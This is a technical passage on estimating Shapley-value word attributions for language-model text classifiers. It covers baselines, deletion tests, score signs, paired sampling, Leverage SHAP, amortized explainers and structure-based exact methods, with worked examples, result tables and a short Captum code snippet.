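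The two best options were the mask token and the attention mask, which hides a token from the rest of the network. With BERT on SST-2, a zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, deleting tokens was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. This is surprising because those texts should look the most natural, but it is possibly because a plausible word can carry evidence for the wrong class, which lowers accuracy even when the text is ordinary.

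Lu's example shows how this can distort a Shapley score. BERT gave "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but gave "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. If "practice" replaces "plot" when it is removed, restoring "plot" appears to lower the probability of "negative" by 0.48. However, the reference ranking lists "plot" as the second-strongest evidence for "negative". The credit measures the difference between the two words, so the replacement can affect it more than the original does.

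Lu then gave less weight to replacements that were informative by themselves. With BERT, this improved faithfulness on all five text datasets, whether the replacements came from other texts or from a language model. The sample size was 1,000 throughout, so the improvement didn't come from more sampling, but better baselines may not be the only reason for it. The weights reduce only the value without the word, which raises the scores of words whose replacements tend to be informative. The scores also no longer add up to the change in output.

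#### Why unnatural texts can also help

A deletion test also masks words, so it may favour methods that do the same. Hase and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained some models on an extra copy of each text with most of its tokens removed, which raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. They then compared LIME with integrated gradients, allowing each about 1,000 passes. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points (higher is better).

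| Dataset | Ordinary model: LIME | Integrated gradients | Trained on incomplete texts: LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 16.8 | 36.3 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 26.5 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 17.8 | 22.1 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 15.5 | 28.6 | 11.8 |

LIME did better throughout, but its lead shrank by a third to a half once the models had learned to handle incomplete texts. Much of this is because nearly all the drops were smaller in these models. But the ratio between the two methods also fell on every dataset, so part of LIME's advantage on ordinary models may have come from finding masks that those models handled poorly.

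Madsen and colleagues found evidence pointing the other way. They fine-tuned RoBERTa while masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half the examples in each batch, then tested nine explanation methods on 16 datasets. Methods that mask words became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient methods, though some gradient methods also improved. Their test recalculates the scores after each round of masking, and one of the masking methods searches directly for the masking order that does best on this test. Neither study included Shapley sampling, but together they show that a model's training can change how methods that remove words compare with gradient methods.

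More specifically, a coalition method can lose when the explanation and the test replace removed tokens differently. In the 2020 study, Atanasova and colleagues used the value zero for removed tokens in occlusion, which for BERT means the padding token, but their deletion test used a mask token. If their Shapley sampling also used zero, it measured the model's reaction to one kind of damaged text but was tested on another.

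One way to check whether the baseline is the problem is to repeat the explanations with a padding token, a mask token and the attention mask, keeping the number of orders and the deletion test the same. The baseline matters if the results differ by more than they do between random seeds. Running the deletion test with each replacement can also help. If each baseline does best when the test uses the same one, the result reflects the choice of replacement as much as the importance of the words.

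### Averaging over all sizes, testing from the full text

An exact Shapley value can also lose, because it answers a different question from the deletion test. Let $\Delta_k(i)$ be token $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ other tokens. The Shapley value gives every size the same weight:

$$\phi_i=\frac1L\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\Delta_k(i)$$

In "not very good", the contributions to the probability of "positive" change a great deal with the size of the coalition:

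| Word | Added to no words | Added to one | Added to two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.86 | −0.453 |
| very | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.023 |
| good | +0.40 | +0.13 | −0.30 | +0.077 |

The column for two words is the same as occlusion, and it alone determines what happens when the first word is masked. In a 100-token text, masking the top 10% involves only coalitions of 90 or more tokens, which supply a tenth of the weight in a Shapley value. A gradient depends on the model's behaviour at the full text, so it may suit the early part of the test better.

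How much this matters depends on how far the test goes. Suppose a classifier starts at a probability of 0.20 for "positive". The word "superb" adds 0.30, and "five" and "stars" add 0.40 together but nothing separately, so the full text reaches 0.90. The Shapley values are 0.30 for "superb" and 0.20 each for "five" and "stars". Occlusion gives 0.30 to "superb" and 0.40 each to "five" and "stars".

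| Ranking | One word masked | Two words masked | All masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley: superb, five, stars | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Occlusion: five, stars, superb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Occlusion wins if the test stops after one word, because masking "five" destroys the whole phrase. Its second step masks "stars", which no longer has any effect. The Shapley ranking wins over the full curve, with an area of 0.45 compared with 0.52 for occlusion. The difference between the two targets therefore better explains a loss on a test that masks only a few words than a loss on one that masks them all, as the 2020 test did.

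Kwon and Zou (2022) show in *WeightedSHAP* that even exact Shapley values can rank features poorly. They used a linear model with 100 features, each pair correlated at 0.6, for which they could calculate every $\Delta_k$ from a formula. They added the features back from the largest absolute score to the smallest and summed the errors in the recovered prediction. The total error was 1.65 for Shapley values and 1.49 for the contribution to the largest coalition alone. Their own method, which chooses the weight for each coalition size, reached 0.77. It picks the weights that minimize this total, and the options include equal weights, which give the Shapley value, so it can't do worse than the Shapley value on this measure. But on a fraud dataset, it also did better on a measure that the weights were not chosen to improve, reaching a classification score with 14 features that the Shapley ranking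 never reached with any number.

This result differs from the linear model at the start of this section, where all coalitions gave the same contribution, because Kwon and Zou replace missing features with what the remaining features predict. Adding a feature therefore also adds information about others that correlate with it. With a fixed padding or mask token, that effect disappears, and coalition size matters only if the model combines words nonlinearly. Their results show that equal weights can be a bad choice, but they come from tabular data and images of digits and don't show how often this happens with text.

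They also found that the contribution to the largest coalition was the hardest to estimate. Each token has only one such coalition, so the difficulty must have come from estimating that coalition's value, for which they had to train a second model. This finding doesn't apply to text with a fixed baseline either, because one pass per token then gives the exact contribution.

The direct test is to compute exact Shapley values on texts of 12 to 14 tokens and run the same deletion test on them. In the study by Eggen and colleagues, exact values roughly matched the best attention-based gradient on short sentences, so the difference in targets doesn't always lower their score. If exact values do score worse than the gradient, a second check is to rank the words only by their contributions to large coalitions. This needs no extra passes if the program recorded how many tokens were present when it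 measured each contribution.

### Signed and unsigned scores

The 2020 results differ more clearly between signed and unsigned scores than between sampling and gradients. Four versions of the gradient methods probably ignored sign: both versions of saliency, and the L2-norm versions of input times gradient and guided backpropagation. The other five methods kept it: Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion, and the mean versions of input times gradient and guided backpropagation. The worst of the four unsigned methods beat the best of the five signed ones in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Each cell shows the area under the performance curve for the worst unsigned method, then for the best signed one (lower is better).

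| Model | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.0 / 48.1 | 50.2 / 59.0 | 39.3 / 42.2 |
| CNN | 34.3 / 47.1 | 49.8 / 59.1 | 35.9 / 44.9 |
| LSTM | 38.3 / 44.5 | 36.2 / 43.6 | 37.2 / 43.7 |

The mean version of saliency is unsigned only if the program took absolute values before averaging. Captum does this by default, through its `abs` option. The 2020 results are consistent with that setting, since the mean and L2 versions differ by less than 0.6 points in every combination.

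The mean may do badly because positive and negative coordinates cancel. This is more likely than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens, because averaging absolute values, which is probably how saliency was computed, involves just as many numbers and works well.

This explains why signed gradients did badly, but not why Shapley sampling did, since it has no coordinates to cancel. The cause there may be how the scores are ranked. A word with a large negative score goes to the end of a signed ranking and near the front of an unsigned one. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which BERT's L2-norm gradient ranked "eastwood" highest, while input times gradient and LIME ranked it lowest. One would expect this if the word had a strong effect against the class.

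There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis that sampled scores would do better if their sign were ignored. When a model's prediction is correct, masking the evidence for it should lower performance and masking the evidence against it should help, so a signed ranking puts the two in the right order. In "not very good", ranking the exact Shapley values by absolute size would move "good" ahead of "very" and worsen the area from 0.28 to 0.41.

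In other studies, signed scores such as Lu and Ma's Shapley values and Hase and colleagues' LIME scores also did well. Hase and colleagues tested a plain gradient summed with its signs too, and it did very badly. Its comprehensiveness was 7.1 on SNLI, against 82.2 for LIME, and 2.4 on BoolQ, against 52.0 for LIME. These results confirm that adding up signed gradients is a mistake, but they also show that a method can keep the sign and still find the words that matter.

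However, signed scores are more vulnerable to a set-up mistake. If a program explains the wrong class in a two-class task, the signed rankings are reversed, while absolute values stay the same. Something similar happens on misclassified texts if the masking follows the scores for the predicted class. Unlike noise, a partly reversed ranking would explain how sampling could do worse than chance on movie reviews, though there is no direct evidence that this happened in 2020.

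To test whether the sign is responsible, one can rank the existing sampled scores by absolute value and repeat the deletion test, which takes almost no extra computation. If the gap to the gradient closes, the sign caused it. It also helps to separate correct from incorrect predictions and to check that masking the top word usually lowers the probability of the class being explained. If masking usually raises that probability, the program is probably using the wrong class or a reversed sign.

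Taking the absolute value of a word's Shapley value can't undo cancellation that occurred in the averaging. The credits for "good" range from −0.30 to +0.46 depending on the order, but they average only +0.077, and taking the absolute value leaves that score just as small. Averaging the absolute credits instead gives 0.34, which shows that the word matters a great deal in most contexts. This average isn't a Shapley value, but comparing the two can reveal whether important words score low because their effects cancel.

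Readers of published comparisons often can't make these checks. Madsen and colleagues note that papers frequently leave out whether they used signed or absolute scores, and that this detail is often only in the code.

### Which causes more sampling can cure

| Cause | Result that points to it | Do more orders help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | the deletion result improves with more orders | yes |
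| Unnatural coalitions | the result changes with the baseline | no |
| Different target | exact Shapley values lose, and contributions to large coalitions do better | no |
| Sign | ranking by absolute value closes the gap | no |

For the last three, sampling more orders makes the scores more stable, but they converge to values that already do badly on the test. If the baseline draws replacement words at random, more draws reduce the noise from that choice but don't remove a bias the replacements share.

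Several causes can operate at once, so it helps to test them on the same texts. The way that uses the least compute is to take texts of 12 tokens and store the model's output for all 4,096 coalitions of each text's tokens. Those outputs are enough to calculate exact Shapley values, occlusion scores and sampled estimates with any number of token orders. They are also enough for the deletion test if it uses the same replacement token. Only the gradient and a second baseline require more runs of the model. With two baselines, 100 texts take about 819,000 forward passes, or 14 minutes at a thousand passes per second.

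Such an experiment can show whether the baseline, the target or the sign is a problem for a particular classifier. It will probably understate the effect of noise on long reviews, which have more words to rank and scores that are closer together. The only direct check for long reviews is to sample more orders on a few full-length texts and see whether the deletion result still improves.

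## Ways to get a better estimate for the same computation

Drawing more orders reduces sampling noise, but some methods reduce it without running the model more often. The simplest change only which orders or coalitions the program picks. Others give up detail, need days of computation beforehand, or work only for certain kinds of model. None of them fixes a bad baseline or the wrong choice of output.

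### Pairing each order with its reverse

Sampling each order together with its reverse can reduce the error, because a word that comes early in one comes late in the other, and the errors in its two credits often cancel. In "not very good", the credit for "good" is −0.30 in the order "not, very, good" and +0.40 in "good, very, not", which average 0.05. The other two pairs average 0.13 and 0.05, and the average of all three pairs is the Shapley value, 0.077. With 12 sampled pairs, the standard error is 0.011, compared with 0.071 for 24 independent orders, which take the same number of forward passes. Independent sampling would need about 1,000 orders to reach 0.011.

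The gain is this large because the biggest joint effect in the example, the −0.60 from "not" and "good", involves only two words. Whichever word comes second gets the whole effect, and the other word gets it in the reverse order. Averaging an order with its reverse therefore always gives each word exactly −0.30, so two-word effects cause no error.

Effects that involve more words benefit less. Suppose $k$ words have a joint effect of 1, which goes to whichever comes last. For one of these words, the variance of the average credit over two orders is

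$$\frac{k-1}{2k^2}\ \text{for independent orders},\qquad \frac{k-2}{2k^2}\ \text{for an order and its reverse}$$

Pairing removes all the variance for two words and half of it for three, but only 11% for ten. Even in "not very good", it reduces the standard error for "very" only from 0.012 to 0.011, because the word's two-word effects are small. Pairing can also hurt when a word matters most with very few or nearly all of the others present, because its two credits will be similar and the second order will add little information.

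The SHAP library's permutation method already pairs its orders. Captum's doesn't, but the function that supplies its orders is easy to replace:

```python
def paired(num_features, n_samples):
    for _ in range(n_samples // 2):
        order = torch.randperm(num_features).tolist()
        yield order
        yield order[::-1]

svs.permutation_generator = paired
```

In the earlier Captum code, `n_samples` then has to be 2, so that each run returns the average of one pair. The standard error should come from the spread between these averages, because the two orders within a pair aren't independent.

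### Covering every coalition size

Stratified sampling adds each word to coalitions of every size equally often, instead of choosing the sizes at random. For "good", 70% of the variance comes from differences in average credit between positions, and stratifying removes that part.

However, it is hard to fix every word's position while keeping the orders otherwise random. The simple way is to estimate each word separately, which takes two forward passes per credit instead of one. With the same 72 passes as 24 orders, each of the three words gets 12 credits, and the standard error for "good" falls from 0.071 to 0.055. The gain is modest, and it disappears if a word's effect depends on which words are present but not on how many.

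### Better coalitions for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP can easily use both ideas, because every coalition helps to estimate every token's score. Covert and Lee proposed pairing each coalition $S$ with its complement, the tokens not in $S$. Because the scores must add up to a fixed total, the regression then depends only on the differences $v(S)-v(N\setminus S)$. If two words have a joint effect $w$, it contributes $w$ to this difference when both words are in $S$, $-w$ when both are outside it, and 0 when only one is in $S$. A linear formula that adds $w/2$ for each word in $S$ and subtracts $w/2$ for each word outside it gives the same three values. As with reversed orders, two-word effects therefore cause no error once there are enough pairs to determine the scores.

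Each pair takes two passes but gives only one equation, so a 100-token text needs at least 198 passes instead of 99. This makes pairing a poor choice for very small samples.

Covert and Lee measured how many samples KernelSHAP needed to reach the same accuracy with and without pairing. Without pairing, it needed 7 to 14 times as many samples on three tabular datasets explained with boosted trees. It needed only 2.5 times as many on the fourth dataset, which had 100 genes as features and used a logistic regression. The average is about 9 times, but the gene dataset is the closest to a text in number of features.

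They could prove a benefit from pairing only for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP, and only under a condition on the value function. Without the condition, pairing still lowers the variance of each average in the regression, but a score combines several of these averages, so its variance could in principle rise. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, proves a benefit for the ordinary version of KernelSHAP by working out how its errors behave in large samples. In the paper's small numerical example, the paired estimates were already very accurate on average at a sample size of 256.

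Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, improve the choice of coalition sizes. KernelSHAP chooses them by the regression weights alone, but a coalition's influence on the fit also depends on how far it can pull the scores. This is its leverage, which for a coalition of $k$ tokens is

$$\ell(S)\propto w(S)\,k(L-k)\propto\frac{1}{\binom{L}{k}}$$

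There are $\binom{L}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$, so sampling by leverage makes every size equally likely. In a 100-token text, coalitions with only one token present or only one missing make up about one draw in 50, instead of one in five. The regression then reweights the coalitions to correct for the change in sampling.

Musco and Witter tested their method, Leverage SHAP, on eight tabular datasets with tree models, whose exact Shapley values are easy to compute. These are the mean squared errors, relative to the size of the true scores, on the four datasets with the most features. Every method ran the model ten times per feature.

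| Dataset | KernelSHAP without pairs | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |
| Correlated | 0.0471 | 0.0117 | 0.0066 |
| Independent | 0.0269 | 0.0051 | 0.0026 |

The SHAP library already uses pairs and avoids drawing the same coalition twice. Together these cut the error by a factor of 4 to 8, and Leverage SHAP cut it by a further 29% to 49%. Pairing therefore matters more than the choice of coalition sizes. In Musco and Witter's separate tests, pairing reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about four or more in every setting.

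They also proved that the number of runs needed for a given quality of fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Later work, which they cite, established similar guarantees for KernelSHAP. The scores are also further from the Shapley values when the model has strong joint effects. The proof doesn't formally cover the released program, which uses a form of stratified sampling that fixes the number of coalitions of each size.

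None of these tests used text. The best evidence for language models comes from Fumagalli and colleagues' tests on 14-token texts, where an improved KernelSHAP needed about an eighth as many runs as permutation sampling. Yang and colleagues measured instability using Captum's KernelSHAP, which doesn't pair its coalitions, so a good implementation would probably be more stable than they found.

Refitting the regression to coalitions that the model has already evaluated can also improve the estimate. Randl and colleagues fit the regression to 200 random subsets of their paired coalitions and average the results, which requires no further model runs. With five retrieved documents, the averaged scores were closer to the exact Shapley values than those from a single regression. A single regression on paired coalitions gave the most repeatable scores. Neither the gain in accuracy nor the gain in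 repeatability made the scores more faithful.

### Scoring fewer units

Grouping tokens saves computation but loses detail. An analyst can recover some of that detail by scoring sentences first, then scoring the words in only the most important ones.

Suppose a document has 40 sentences of 20 tokens each. With 25 orders, scoring every token takes 20,001 passes, while scoring every sentence takes 1,001. If the analyst then splits the top four sentences into tokens and keeps the other 36 whole, each order has 116 steps, so the second stage takes 2,901 passes. The two stages together take 3,902 passes, about a fifth as many as scoring every token.

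In the second stage, the tokens of a sentence stay next to each other in every order. The resulting scores, called Owen values, add up within each group to the group's score. If "not very" is a group in the running example, "not" gets −0.44 and "very" gets −0.01, which add up to the group's −0.45. These scores differ slightly from the ordinary Shapley values because Owen values leave out orders that separate "not" from "very".

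*TextGenSHAP* uses three levels (passages, sentences and words) to explain answers that Google's T5 models generate from ten documents. With 100 orders, word-level scores for one answer took 20.3 hours with T5-XXL and 12.3 hours with the smaller T5-large. Splitting only the passages and sentences that scored above a threshold cut the time to 2.0–4.8 hours for T5-XXL and 49 minutes to 2.3 hours for T5-large, depending on the threshold.

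A second technique made these runs faster without changing the scores. Different coalitions often lead to the same answer, so the program keeps a tree of the answers it has already seen. It runs the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, once to check whether the model would give one of them again. If not, the model generates a new answer token by token. With both techniques, the runs took 1.1 to 4.2 hours for T5-XXL and 10 to 35 minutes for T5-large.

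The main risk is that words in a low-scoring passage never get a score. A passage can score low because it contains strong evidence both for and against an answer, or because other passages repeat the same evidence. If ten passages all state the same fact, each gets about a tenth of the credit, and all of them may fall below the threshold. Splitting a few low-scoring passages as well can check for this with little extra computation.

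### Training a model to predict the scores

An amortized explainer is a second model trained on sampled explanations to predict the scores for a new text in one pass. Yang and colleagues built theirs from BERT, with a linear layer that turns each token's final vector into a score. They trained it on 25-order explanations, about 25,000 for Yelp reviews and 9,815 for MNLI.

The explainer takes less than 50 milliseconds per text. Its rankings correlated with rankings from 25 sampled orders at 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, which is about as good as sampling three orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. Correcting for noise in the 25-order rankings raises the correlations to about 0.67 and 0.48.

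A trained explainer saves time only after a lot of initial computation. About 5,000 Yelp explanations were enough for good results, but at 184 seconds each they take 255 hours on one processor. In that time, the processor could produce three-order explanations, which are about as good, for roughly 42,000 reviews. Training an explainer makes sense for a service that explains every decision, but not for a study of a few thousand texts. The training also has to be repeated for each new classifier.

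In a deletion test that masked up to 20% of the tokens, the explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000. The second result is surprising for Yelp, where the explainer correlated better with the reference than KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions did (0.61 against 0.51). The likely reason is that the correlation counts every token, while the deletion test depends on the few with the highest scores. An explainer can learn which words usually matter and still miss a rare word that decides a particular review.

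A trained explainer gives the same scores every time for the same input, but retraining it changes them. When Yang and colleagues retrained theirs on the same data with different seeds, the rankings from two versions had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp, compared with 0.84 for two runs of 25-order sampling. On MNLI, the correlations were about equal, at 0.77 for the explainer and 0.75 for sampling.

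Yang and colleagues also used the Yelp explainer on SST-2 film reviews, with the classifier trained on Yelp. The explainer's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with those from 25-order sampling. KernelSHAP with 100 coalitions reached 0.46 and took over 90 times as long as the explainer. So some of what the explainer learned carried over to another kind of review, although they advise against relying on this without checking.

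#### Adding a few sampled orders

Sampling can also start from the explainer's prediction. Yang and colleagues average the predicted scores with the credits from a few new orders. The table gives the correlation with 25-order sampling.

| New orders | Yelp: sampling alone | With the explainer | MNLI: sampling alone | With the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.61 | – | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
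| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On Yelp, three orders with the explainer were as good as five without it, but most of the advantage had gone by five orders. The published procedure adds up $m+1$ sets of scores but divides by $m$, the number of new orders. This doesn't affect the ranking, but with two new orders it makes the scores about 50% too large.

#### Cheaper training data

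FastSHAP, an earlier method for tables and images, trains the explainer directly on the model's outputs for random coalitions, so it doesn't need explanations computed in advance. Yang and colleagues found it hard to adapt to text because the language models' memory use limited them to 32 coalitions per text. The resulting correlations were 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI.

They attribute this to unstable scores from so few coalitions. But an explainer doesn't necessarily need accurate scores for each training text. If $\hat\phi$ is an unbiased sampled score with variance $\sigma^2$ and $g$ is the explainer's prediction, the expected squared error in training is

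$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-\hat\phi)^2\bigr]=(g-\phi)^2+\sigma^2$$

The noise adds a constant to the expected training loss, so the best prediction is still the true Shapley value $\phi$. For the same computation, 25,000 texts with five orders each might therefore train a better explainer than 5,000 texts with 25 orders each. Noisy scores make training slower and less steady, so this is worth testing on a small scale first.

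#### Results on other classifiers

Schwarzenberg and colleagues had trained similar explainers in 2021. They copied the classifier's own encoder, added a new output layer and trained it on explanations sampled with 20 orders each. For an XLNet classifier of sentence pairs, computing explanations for just under 100,000 training texts took over 600 GPU hours, and training the explainer took less than seven. The explainer then processed about 10,000 test pairs in 2 minutes 5 seconds, compared with 48 hours for sampling.

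The explainer's squared error against the 20-order scores was lower than that of sampling with up to ten orders. For an ELECTRA classifier that detects paraphrases, it did better than sampling with 19 orders. Squared error is a poor guide to ranking, so these results are not necessarily better than those of Yang and colleagues, though they look much stronger. Yang and colleagues' explainer had a lower squared error on MNLI than a second run of 25-order sampling, but its ranking was much worse.

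The explainer's errors can also be systematically misleading. In one sentence pair labelled a contradiction, sampling gave "running" a positive score and the explainer gave it a negative one. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned from its training data to treat a verb appearing in both sentences as evidence against a contradiction, and applied this pattern where it didn't hold. They stress that nothing guarantees accuracy on new texts.

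The predicted scores should add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the text and its output on the baseline. Checking this takes two passes through the classifier. If the sum is far off, the text needs a sampled explanation.

### Using the structure of the model

Some models need no sampling because their structure makes the average over coalitions easy to calculate. QuadraSHAP, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, covers models in which each feature multiplies the output by a factor of its own. If feature $j$ has the factor $u_j$, the value of a coalition is the product of its members' factors, and the Shapley value is

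$$\phi_i=(u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-t+t\,u_j)\,dt$$

To see why, suppose we include each of the other features with probability $t$. Feature $j$ contributes a factor of $u_j$ with probability $t$ and 1 otherwise, so its average factor is $1-t+t\,u_j$. Averaging over all $t$ from 0 to 1 gives every coalition size the same weight, as the Shapley formula requires. With two features whose factors are 2 and 3, the first gets $\int_0^1(1+2t)\,dt=2$ and the second gets $2\int_0^1(1+t)\,dt=3$. The sum, 5, equals the full value of 6 minus the empty value of 1.

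With $L$ features, the function inside the integral is a polynomial, so evaluating it at $L/2$ well-chosen points (rounded up) gives the exact integral. Fewer points are enough if a small error is acceptable. On text classifiers with 5,000 word features, five or six points kept the error below one millionth. Explaining a text took 1.5 to 24 seconds on an ordinary processor, while an earlier exact method did not finish any of the 100 texts within five minutes.

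The method also handles sums of products, which include decision trees, some support vector machines, and logistic regression if the output is the odds. It doesn't make transformers tractable. In "not very good", adding "good" to the empty text multiplies the probability of "positive" by 1.8, but adding it to "not" multiplies the probability by 0.5, so "good" has no single factor. Any value function can be written as a sum of products, but the sum may need as many terms as there are coalitions. Attention makes each token's influence depend on all the others, and no one knows how to write a transformer as a short sum.

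#### What gradient approximations assume

A similar integral connects Shapley values to gradients. Let $F(t_1,\dots,t_L)$ be the average value when each token $i$ is present with probability $t_i$. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

For "good" in the running example, the derivative is $0.40-0.54t-0.16t^2$. It falls from +0.40 at $t=0$, the effect of adding "good" to the empty text, to −0.30 at $t=1$, the word's occlusion score. Its integral from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, +0.077.

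Integrated gradients have the same form but replace the random coalitions with blends of the baseline and the text. The two methods give the same scores if the output changes linearly as any one token is blended in while the others stay fixed. A product of two inputs meets this condition, but $\min(x_1,x_2)$ does not, which is why the two methods gave different scores for it earlier. GradientSHAP relies on the same linearity assumption. DeepSHAP passes scores backwards through the network and relies instead on the assumption that the Shapley values of separate layers can be combined into those of the whole network.

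Transformers satisfy neither assumption in general. Integrated gradients can still be a good choice, but adding more points doesn't make them a more accurate estimate of the Shapley values. Computing exact Shapley values for a few short texts shows how large the difference is for a particular classifier.

### Saving calls when the model generates text

For models that generate text, Naudot and colleagues compare storing outputs with limiting the coalitions. Their sliding window scores a few neighbouring features at a time and leaves everything outside the window in place. A window of one feature is occlusion, and a window covering the whole prompt gives the Shapley values. The table shows the number of calls for ten features and which guarantees each method keeps.

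| Method | Calls for 10 features | Scores add up to the total | Equal features get equal scores | Features with no effect get zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions, new output each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| All coalitions, stored outputs | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three features | 64 | no | no | yes |
| Occlusion | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The guarantees in the first row apply only if the outputs match. When the model samples its words at random, removing an irrelevant feature usually changes the output a little, so the feature still gets a nonzero score.

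Even if the program stores the outputs, an explanation computed from newly generated ones may differ. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing outputs can make the model seem more consistent than it is. Averaging several outputs per coalition reduces the noise but requires more model calls. The scores are guaranteed to add up if the program stores these averages, but not if it draws new outputs each time it evaluates a coalition.

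For "not very good", a sliding window of two words gives "not" −0.78, "very" −0.035 and "good" −0.25. These scores add up to −1.065 instead of −0.40, and "good" has the wrong sign, as it does with occlusion. Words near the edge of a prompt also appear in fewer windows, so two words with identical effects can get different scores. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a four-feature example. They print scores of 0.5 and 0.25 for the two equal features, whereas their algorithm gives 1 and 0.75, but the scores differ in both cases.

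The tests used GPT-4.1 mini on prompts that list a patient's symptoms and ask for the likely disease. Scores from new outputs served as the standard. Scores from stored outputs agreed with it most consistently, agreement for occlusion varied a good deal with the number of symptoms, and a three-symptom window was between the two in consistency. From four to ten symptoms, the running time grew exponentially for both full methods and roughly linearly for the window and occlusion. Each running time is an average of only two runs, and the standard scores were also random.

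Storing outputs also helps permutation sampling only when there are few units. With ten sentences and 25 orders, about 30% of the coalitions are repeats, but with 100 tokens only about 1% are, and most of those are the full text. Scoring a fixed answer, as Randl and colleagues do, avoids the random choice of words, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.
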